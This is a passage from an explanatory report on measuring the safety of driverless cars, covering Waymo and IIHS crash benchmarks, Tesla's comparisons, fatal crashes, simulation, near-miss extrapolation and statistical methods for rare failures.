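| Use 2022–2024 instead of 2022 | about 2.9 | 77% |
| As IIHS calculates it | 1.27 | 47% |

Only the adjustment for unreported crashes is exact. The location adjustment uses the 29% increase for all cities combined because Waymo's release notes don't give one for San Francisco. The vehicle-type adjustment is the largest possible effect, which would occur only if trucks and buses drove 10% of the miles without an injury crash. For the period adjustment, the benchmark year is 2022, according to the names of Waymo's 2025 data files. The institute's own San Francisco rate that year was 1.39.

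The four adjustments together account for a factor of about 2.3, which leaves another factor of 2.3 unexplained. The most likely cause is that the two analyses cover different areas. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco County during the study, and Waymo builds its benchmark from the counties where it operates. The reweighting applied to all cities may also be too small for San Francisco.

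Figures from other cities support this explanation. In Phoenix, Waymo's benchmark is 1.95 and the institute's is 1.33, and in Los Angeles they are 2.49 and 1.73. The ratios are 1.47 and 1.44, almost exactly what the adjustment for unreported crashes would produce on its own. Differences that apply in every city, such as the choice of vehicles, therefore seem to be small or to cancel out, and most of the extra gap in San Francisco must come from something local.

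The human data may contain errors. Estimated human driving in the San Francisco area rose 29% between 2023 and 2024, from 8.2 to 10.5 billion miles, while the number of injury crashes hardly changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. California's crash records also often lack coordinates, so the researchers had to match crashes to the area by place name. Any crashes they missed would make their benchmark too low.

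One team's crash count cannot be compared fairly with the other's benchmark, as the last row of the table shows. IIHS judged that 34 of the 75 crashes with a known injury, across all operators, were too minor for a reasonable person to report. Waymo counts every reported injury, and also injuries of unknown severity, which IIHS puts in a separate category. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark gives a reduction of 47%, and comparing the IIHS figure of 0.31 with Waymo's benchmark gives 95%.

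Waymo's published reduction of 90% lies within the 95% interval around the institute's 76%. The institute's figure for San Francisco comes from only five injury crashes in 16 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 20, so the interval is wide, from roughly 43% to 92%. The two methods give different estimates of how dangerous human driving in San Francisco is, but the cars have a large advantage under both.

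The institute estimates that police-reported crashes of all kinds fell by only 35% in San Francisco, which is probably too small a reduction. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in its San Francisco data but only 29% in Phoenix, and Waymo says that California police data systematically omit crashes with only property damage. The omission makes human drivers there look safer than they are.

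### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the institute's sample, 31 (48%) were empty. 19% of the crashes involving an empty car were recorded as more than property damage, compared with 45% of those involving an occupied one.

Jang finds a similar share of empty vehicles, 52%, in the driverless crashes of all operators. Of the more severe driverless crashes, 28% injured somebody, compared with 66% of human crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between 28% and 66%. But occupied cars may drive at different times and on different routes from empty ones, so this comparison also has a selection problem.

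As a rough estimate, if every empty Waymo car had carried someone and its crashes had injured people as often as those of occupied cars do in Jang's data, the number of injury crashes would rise by just over half. Waymo's overall reduction would then fall from 82% to about 72%.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied. Its reduction in crashes where an airbag deploys in any vehicle is also 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the advantage.

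Whether to correct for empty miles depends on the claim. An empty car injures fewer people, which is a real reduction in aggregate risk per mile. But this reduction distorts a test of whether the software drives as well as a competent person, because it doesn't come from better driving. A rate per passenger journey would also reflect that empty miles transport nobody, but Waymo doesn't publish mileage with and without passengers.

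### Towed cars

Researchers often treat towing as a sign of a serious crash. In the federal reports that Jang analysed, the automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Damage is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Operators send a tow truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could drive it.

The rule for counting a crash as serious affects which crashes look typical of driverless cars. When Jang counted any tow as serious, the share of crashes that happened while reversing was 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share that were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way was 2.2 times as large. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes were left and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34. The stricter rule can make driverless cars look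 safer than they are, because it leaves out severe damage to the driverless car itself. Reporting the results under both rules is safer than choosing one.

### Tesla's comparison with the average American driver

Tesla's published crash rates are an example of a poorly matched comparison. They cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person watches the road and remains responsible, so even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the person and the system together.

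According to Electrek, Tesla's 2026 figures are one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives figures for Teslas driven by hand. The table converts all these figures, which come from slightly different months, into rates.

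| Driving | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 660,000 | 1.52 |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 0.45 |
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 5.3 million | 0.19 |

About 80% of the difference between the US average and the supervised system appears even when people drive Teslas themselves with features such as automatic emergency braking. Some of that difference must come from the cars, their owners and the roads they use. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman notes that Tesla acknowledges the "US average" car is more than 12 years old, and concludes that none of the company's headline claims hold up under scrutiny.

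Tesla calculated the average from the miles driven by all vehicles and the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. It chose this sample because general police records contain too many minor crashes and fatal crash records contain too few survivable ones. But Tesla tracks major collisions in its own cars mainly by whether airbags or other restraints deployed, and a car can need towing without a deployment. The human count also includes undamaged vehicles that were in the same crash as a towed one. Both differences probably raise the human rate and make the comparison too favorable to Tesla.

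US data don't divide these crashes by road type the way Tesla does, so Tesla applied the split between highway and other driving from its own manually driven cars. It estimated minor collisions in a similar way. Tesla defends this by pointing out that its fleet has over three million US cars, with some in every state, and says it kept adjustments to a minimum to avoid adding bias. It accepts that the average may be too high or too low, and calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct one.

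Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page supporting its request for European approval, gives the latest version of that comparison. The supervised system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. This comparison matches vehicle age and crash definition much better. But Tesla says on the page that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers choose when to turn the system on. If they use it mostly when driving is easy, it will look safer than it is.

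In January 2023, Tesla revised the crash rates from its earlier safety reports, merging two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features and one without. A combined rate should lie between the two it replaces, but *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that it was higher than both in 8 of 11 quarters. Goodall thinks this is probably because Tesla also reclassified some crashes. Of the other three quarters, the one with the most even split between the two categories implied that people drove 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them, although automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive. Goodall couldn't determine the cause, but a higher crash rate without Autopilot makes Autopilot look better.

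A poor match can also make Tesla look worse. Fortune (2026) compared 14 reported robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver, which makes the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often. But operators have to report some contacts that Tesla's sensors might not register as even a minor collision, and Tesla extrapolated the 229,000-mile figure itself.

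### The RAVE checklist

In 2025, researchers from Waymo, IIHS and several other organisations published a common set of good practices, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, a study should match its crash outcomes to its measure of exposure and account for geography, road type, operating conditions and the system's operational design domain. Teoh and colleagues say that one of the checklist's key recommendations is to reconcile the different rules for reporting crashes.

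The checklist also advises giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, the form Tesla uses. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50%, and going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%, but the two improvements look equal in miles per crash because both add 250,000.

Waymo says the checklist is being developed into an international standard, but gives no date. It has also published an assessment of how well its own methods comply. Following the checklist won't by itself produce a single answer, because people who helped write it worked on both San Francisco analyses, and the two benchmarks differ by a factor of five. A standard could reduce the difference by specifying how to draw the boundary of the comparison area and requiring every study to publish the human rate before and after each adjustment.

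## What do the driverless-car records show, and where do they run out?

An uncertain benchmark matters less when the measured advantage is large, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers is large in every main comparison. Waymo's own researchers produced the 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues and the figures on the company's safety website. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a comparison of insurance claims in collaboration with Waymo. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which car insurers fund, used Waymo's mileage but collected the human crash records and judged the severity of each Waymo crash themselves.

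| Comparison | Driverless miles | Harm counted | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% | 71% to 99% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| IIHS | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
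| Waymo's website | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo's website | 271.3 million | Serious-injury or fatal crashes | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals for Swiss Re and for Waymo's website are exact Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts and percentages, with the human benchmark treated as known.

The Swiss Re study counts third-party liability claims, which other people make against a driver's insurer, so it avoids the problem of crashes that nobody reports to the police. It also tends to count crashes for which the driver was responsible, because someone who rear-ends a Waymo car usually has no claim against Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives Waymo's counts as nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. The percentages imply that human drivers would have had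 about 75 and 25 respectively.

Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's claim rates were 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for bodily injury, so having newer cars explains little of its advantage. Waymo says it "completely eliminated" bodily-injury claims in an earlier Swiss Re study, but that study covered only 3.8 million miles. At the human rate in the later study, human drivers would have had about four such claims over that distance. Zero claims is therefore compatible with a true rate only 20% below the human one.

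Nearly all the miles in the smaller studies are also in Waymo's total of 271.3 million, so an early run of good luck would have improved every result. The agreement between these comparisons still shows that the advantage doesn't depend on one definition of a crash or one human benchmark.

All the studies depend on Waymo's mileage figures, but a modest error in those figures wouldn't explain the cars' lower injury-crash rate. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same reported mileage. Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold for the two rates to be equal.

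The serious-injury result is based on only about three crashes, against an expected 58. Even if the cars' true crash rate were at the upper end of its interval, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high to erase their advantage. San Francisco accounts for about 32 of the 58 expected crashes. If its benchmark were five times too high, the expected total for all cities would fall to about 32, and the cars would still have had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, with a lower bound of 73%.

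One more crash changes a count of three noticeably. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports a July crash in Los Angeles, where Waymo had no serious-injury crashes through June. According to Waymo, a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck the Waymo vehicle. A fourth crash against the same 58 would change the interval to 82–98%, and the conclusion would still hold.

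### Which crashes the cars avoid

Almost half of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections. Its cars had 15 of these, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared to an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

The IIHS data distinguish rear-end crashes in which a car struck the vehicle ahead from those in which it was struck. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars struck the vehicle ahead twice, a rate per mile 91% below that for human drivers. Other drivers struck them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human drivers, but the interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so it barely includes 1, which would mean no difference.

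Other drivers appear to have caused most of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 police-reportable crashes. A journalist writing *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* for Understanding AI read reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

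But fault is a poor substitute for the crash rate. Total risk includes crashes that other people cause, and a careful driver avoids some of those. Operators also write the descriptions that researchers use to assign blame. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang tested whether a language model could identify from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded damage showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven, even though Jang had instructed it to ignore fault.

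### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most operators don't publish their mileage, so Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. From 2,450 federal reports of crashes involving automated cars, he took the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compared them with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Two differences held under every definition of a serious or reportable crash that he tried. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), and so did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times as large).

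A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them involving a single vehicle. If a fleet halves the single-vehicle crashes to 10 but still has the other 80, single-vehicle crashes make up 11% of its total. If it still has 20 single-vehicle crashes but doubles the others to 160, the share is also 11%. Jang's method gives both fleets the same result, although the first is safer than human drivers and the second is much more dangerous.

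Rate studies supply this missing evidence for Waymo, but not for other operators. Kusano and colleagues found significant reductions in both intersection and single-vehicle injury crashes, so Waymo's small shares of these crashes probably do reflect fewer crashes.

The finding about turns is also the less secure of the two. The federal data don't record crash types in enough detail to check the language model's coding of turning crashes, so Jang used a cruder count of every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. These still made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers in the unweighted comparisons, but not after he reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate. Jang also cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113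 human ones. They found that crashes while turning were about twice as frequent for the automated group, and crashes at dawn or dusk about five times as frequent. Their data include cars with a human driver, so the results don't directly contradict Jang's.

Jang gets closer to measuring driving skill by comparing how often driverless cars strike another vehicle from behind with how often they are struck. The method, called quasi-induced exposure, assumes that a vehicle's chance of being struck from behind depends on how much it drives, so the number of times it is struck can stand in for mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, with an interval of 5 to 23, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

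Abrupt braking would distort this measure, because it would lead other drivers to hit the car and so make the car's record of striking others look better. The IIHS result is somewhat reassuring, because the estimated rate at which Waymo's cars are struck per mile is lower than for human-driven cars. We would expect it to be higher if abrupt braking were a serious problem.

### Austin and cyclists

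Some of the counts behind the overall results are very small. In Austin, the IIHS estimate of Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human one, but it comes from only two crashes in about 560,000 miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.13 to 3.7, so the cars could have been far safer than human drivers or more than three times as dangerous.

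By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with an expected 68. The 3% excess was therefore almost certainly due to chance, although Waymo's website uses a different definition of a crash.

The record for cyclists is harder to interpret because two sources disagree. IIHS counted three crashes between Waymo cars and cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 2.5. The rate ratio is 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's website reports 9 cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65, a reduction of 86%. If the benchmark is exact, the interval for that reduction is roughly 74% to 94%, equivalent to a rate ratio between 0.06 and 0.26. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to fully explain the difference between the sources.

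Much of the difference comes from the human benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark works out to 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, nearly five times the IIHS rate of 0.05, even though the IIHS rate also includes crashes without injuries. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 14 cyclist crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and nine crashes would not be significantly fewer.

Waymo's benchmark is probably nearer the truth, because Waymo adjusts it for unreported injuries and for its cars' concentration in dense districts, where many people cycle. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the federal reports probably include very minor contacts with cyclists that police records leave out, which would make the cars look worse in their study. Still, the claim that Waymo protects cyclists depends on these adjustments in a way that its overall injury result does not.

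### Three fatal crashes

The IIHS data contain no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo car. On the same kinds of streets in the same areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

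Fatal crashes have occurred since. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) put the total at three as of 28 August 2026.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** An empty Waymo car had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. According to Waymo's account in Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an SUV hit that car at high speed and caused a six-car pileup, which killed one person and injured five. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724*, published by the US road safety agency, gives the Waymo car's speed as zero.
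- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A Waymo car was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcycle approached from behind and hit its rear left corner, according to the report filed with NHTSA. The rider fell into the road, where another vehicle struck him.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a man who had entered the road, and he fell into the opposite lane. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that the police say the Waymo car then hit him. Waymo says that he struck the car's left rear after it had slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

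In these accounts, the Waymo car never starts the conflict, though Waymo supplied much of the detail. The crashes still belong in the comparison because the human rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, including those whose drivers did nothing wrong. Leaving out Waymo's blameless crashes would be fair only if the human rate left out blameless drivers too.

Two of the three happened in the cities and period that Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. That is twice the three deaths expected at the national rate, mainly because the IIHS rate counts every vehicle involved and leaves out freeways.

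Two fatal crashes against an expected six gives a rate ratio of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.2. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so the record narrowly fails a superiority test at the 5% level. It would pass a non-inferiority test with a 10% margin, but only if the human benchmark is no more than about 4% too high. Nobody can guarantee that, because the benchmark is the IIHS rate, which includes heavy trucks and isn't weighted by where Waymo drives.

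The number of serious-injury crashes is a poor guide to the number of deaths here. Waymo's city figures imply one crash with a serious injury or death in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, and two in San Francisco. If these include the two fatal crashes, two of the three killed someone. For human drivers, the IIHS fatal rate is about a tenth of the serious-injury benchmark Waymo uses. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's severe crashes are unusually deadly, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have fallen by 95%.

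At the IIHS rate, a fleet with two fatal crashes needs about 286 million miles for the upper 95% bound on its fatal-crash rate to fall below the human rate. Waymo was 14 million miles short at the end of June, which is less than a month's driving. A third fatal crash in the same cities would raise the required distance to about 352 million miles. The calculation can't include the Dallas crash because Waymo's website gives mileage for only five areas, excluding Dallas.

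### Roads and weather outside the record

The website's comparisons cover only surface streets, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes is not evidence about freeway safety. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare them separately. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that California later barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and that the company said it was suspending freeway driving everywhere.

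The five areas also get little snow. Waymo now operates in other places, including Denver. Whether its record applies there depends on how well evidence from one city transfers to another.

### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese operators

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the institute calculated a crash rate only for Waymo because US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles.

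Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, nearly all in 2023. It stopped driverless operation that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Chen and Shladover's crash rate for Cruise includes contacts of any severity, so it can't be compared with the IIHS figures for Waymo.

Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes to be police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's percentage could be higher because its cars had fewer trivial contacts or because the company described its crashes in more detail, so the difference doesn't show that Cruise was twice as dangerous.

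Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes through 2024, but the federal data don't record any of them as driverless, so they provide almost no evidence of how its cars perform without a driver. The label "driverless" is also unreliable, because Cruise recorded a remote operator for its driverless trips while Waymo recorded no operator. Jang found that selecting only reports with no operator leaves 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, so an analyst who did this might mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's.

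The crash count and estimated mileage that Fortune used for Tesla's robotaxis give a rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles, including minor contacts. A Tesla employee was in the car to intervene for much of that driving, so even an exact rate would partly reflect the employee's performance. Operators are also hard to compare because some companies' federal reports have the whole crash description blacked out, so researchers can't judge how severe the crash was.

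Chinese operators such as Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run large robotaxi services, but the US reporting rules don't apply to crashes in China. A company's own total of miles or rides isn't enough to calculate a comparable crash rate. That would require individual crash reports, driverless mileage for each city and a human benchmark from the same streets.

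## Can evidence be borrowed from simulation, near misses, earlier software or other cities?

Aviation engineers faced the problem of rare harms long before driverless cars existed. Critical systems on airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot show that software meets such a requirement.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average. A single copy would need to run for more than 1.1 million years to reach that total, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years, yet one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

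Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record justifies. Suppose an observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability of a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system must therefore run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before we can give it even odds of running another billion without one.

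Fixing the faults that testing reveals improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Matching human drivers is a much easier target. At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 US death rate is about 270 per billion hours, and a large fleet accumulates hours quickly. But a company also needs evidence before it has a large fleet, and again when it changes the software or enters a new city. It can borrow evidence from elsewhere, but each time it must make an extra assumption.

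### Extrapolating from near misses

A surrogate measure is a frequent, milder event that analysts use to estimate the rate of a rare, serious one. For cars, a common choice is time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Analysts record every case in which this time falls below a threshold, then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to estimate how often it would reach zero.

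Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds, and call the amount by which an encounter falls below it the shortfall. A crash is a shortfall of 1.5 seconds. The standard model gives the chance that a near miss has a shortfall of at least *y* as

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* is the scale of a typical shortfall, and *ξ*, the shape parameter, controls how quickly extreme cases become rare. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*). The table uses an invented fleet with one near miss per 10,000 miles and a *σ* of 0.2 seconds.

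| Shape *ξ* | Near misses per crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,050,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 1,800 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 0.37 |

If human drivers have 0.2 crashes per million miles, the fleet could be far safer than those drivers or nearly twice as dangerous. A million miles would produce 100 near misses, which would give an estimate of *ξ* with a standard error of about 0.1, too large to rule out any row of the table. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 10,000 near misses, or 100 million miles.

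The method also assumes that crashes are extreme versions of near misses. That is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian may hit them without a series of near misses beforehand. Analysts can check the method on human drivers, whose crash rate they know, but software may fail in different ways from humans.

Developers also count disengagements, which occur when a trained driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted models of improving reliability to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data to help plan tests. They warn against treating a falling disengagement rate as proof of safety. Drivers may trust better software more and take over less readily, and a company judged on disengagements has an incentive to reduce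 disengagements rather than the danger.

When a driver takes over and no crash follows, analysts also can't tell from the outcome alone whether the takeover was necessary. They have to simulate what the car and everyone around it would have done if the driver hadn't intervened.

### Simulating the dangerous miles

A simulator can run millions of miles without hurting anyone, but most of them are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling saves effort by making dangerous situations more common and then giving each resulting crash less weight:

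weight = real probability of the situation / simulated probability

estimated crash rate = sum of the weights of all crashes / simulated miles

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once per 100,000 miles, and the software crashes in one of every 50 such cut-ins. The true rate of these crashes is 0.2 per million miles. An ordinary simulation would need 500 million miles to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10%.

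If the simulator instead stages a cut-in once every 10 miles, 50,000 miles will include about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 1/10,000, so the weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by 50,000 miles gives 0.2 crashes per million miles, the same answer as before from a ten-thousandth of the driving.

The small standard error covers only the situations the tester thought to make common. Suppose some other hazard causes one crash per 10 million ordinary miles. The true total is then 0.3 crashes per million miles, but the simulation has less than a 1% chance of showing even one crash of that kind. The estimate will also be five times too low if real drivers cut in once per 20,000 miles instead of once per 100,000, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

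Researchers at the University of Michigan built a simulator on this principle. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) say the technique speeds up the estimation of crash rates by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They tested the planning software from Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated runs and estimated its rate at 0.00416 crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. That is about 2,000 times the human rate, which they put at 1.86 crashes per million miles.

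The factor depends on what counts as a crash. The human figure is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes. If the simulator also counts light bumps, a fairer benchmark would be the 20.2 crashes per million miles from naturalistic driving data, which would lower the factor to about 200. Either way, the planner did very badly, even though it had perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects.

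The result also depends on how the simulated people behave. In one of the crashes, a car cut in front of the Autoware car, which stopped and then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. A real driver might have reacted sooner.

Sun and colleagues don't compare their estimate with crashes on real roads, though doing so wouldn't take much driving because the predicted rate is so high. The simulator predicts that 5,000 miles with a trained driver on board would produce about 21 crashes or takeovers that prevented a crash. If there were only two, the simulator would clearly be wrong. The researchers would have to exclude cases where the real car misread its surroundings, because the simulated car never did.

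Agreement at one crash per 240 miles wouldn't show that the simulator works for a car that crashes once in a million miles. Butler and Finelli make the same point about reliability models, which researchers can check only on software that fails fairly often.

A better test would use a fleet with a long record, such as Waymo's. Researchers could simulate Waymo's software in the cities where it operates, without seeing its crash data, and publish their predictions by crash type. Waymo's cars have had far more front-to-rear injury crashes than intersection injury crashes, so a simulator that predicted the right total with the opposite mix would be right only by chance. Reproducing the human crash rate would be weaker evidence, because the TeraSim researchers tune the simulated traffic to match real accident statistics. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025)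 argues that testers need statistical grounds for deciding when to stop testing and for estimating how much risk remains.

### Multiplying the failure rates of separate parts

Suppose a car has two systems for detecting pedestrians, each of which misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car hits someone only if both miss. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. By the rule of three, showing this directly takes 300 million encounters without a joint miss, while showing that one system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 takes only 30,000 encounters without a miss.

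The saving disappears if the same pedestrians are hard for both systems to see. Suppose all the misses happen in the 1% of encounters with strong glare, where each system misses one pedestrian in 100. Even if the misses are independent within the glare, both systems miss the same pedestrian in one of every 10,000 glare encounters, or one in a million encounters overall. That is 100 times the rate you would get by multiplying the two systems' overall miss rates. Littlewood and Strigini say that differently written programs fail together partly because some inputs are difficult for any program.

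Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for two systems with the same failure probability *p*:

joint failure probability ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. In the glare example *ρ* is only about 0.01, but *ρp* is still 100 times as large as *p*².

Real correlations may be much higher. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognize handwritten letters or small photographs, the correlation between their errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training each network on different images lowered the correlation, but changing the design of one network made almost no difference. These were simple tasks with a single kind of input, so the errors of a camera and a radar might be less correlated. But with a correlation of 0.6, the two pedestrian detectors would both miss about one pedestrian in 17,000, which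 is hardly better than having one detector.

Older experiments with ordinary software also found shared failures. Butler and Finelli describe a test by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still concludes that using different versions increases reliability somewhat. Redundancy is therefore worth having, but a company can't use it to calculate a tiny failure rate unless it also measures the correlation between the versions' failures.

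Measuring the correlation takes about as much data as the company hoped to save. In the pedestrian example, showing that the correlation is low enough requires about 270 million encounters by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, compared with 300 million for testing the whole system directly.

### Counting engineering knowledge as evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, lets an assessor use what engineers already know about the car as evidence. It requires only a partial belief about the crash rate, because nobody has grounds to say how likely every possible rate is.

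In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor has confidence *θ* that the chance of a death per mile is no higher than an engineering target *ε*. The claim to be tested is that it is no higher than a less demanding limit *p*, such as the human rate. After *k* deaths in *n* miles, the lowest confidence in the claim that fits the assessor's beliefs is

*θL*(*a*) / (*θL*(*a*) + (1 − *θ*)*L*(*b*)), where *L*(*x*) = *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

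*L*(*x*) is proportional to the probability of the record if the true rate is *x*. The method puts all the favourable belief on one rate, *a*, at or below the target, and all the remaining belief on another, *b*, above the limit. It chooses the pair that makes the record least reassuring. With no deaths, *a* is the target itself and *b* is barely above the limit. The distance needed for confidence *c* is then

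*n* = ln[(*c* / (1 − *c*)) × ((1 − *θ*) / *θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*)

For a target 100 times better than the human rate, 95% confidence and a *θ* of 0.9, the logarithm is 0.747 and *p* − *ε* is 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles. This gives the 69 million miles mentioned earlier.

A single death changes the result drastically. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that a car as safe as the assessor hoped would have exactly this rate, since such a car would almost never kill anyone. The assessor who was 90% confident now needs about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the classical method. If the lowest possible rate were 10⁻¹² instead, the assessor would need 0.9 billion miles. This dependence on the minimum rate is uncomfortable because nobody can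 measure it.

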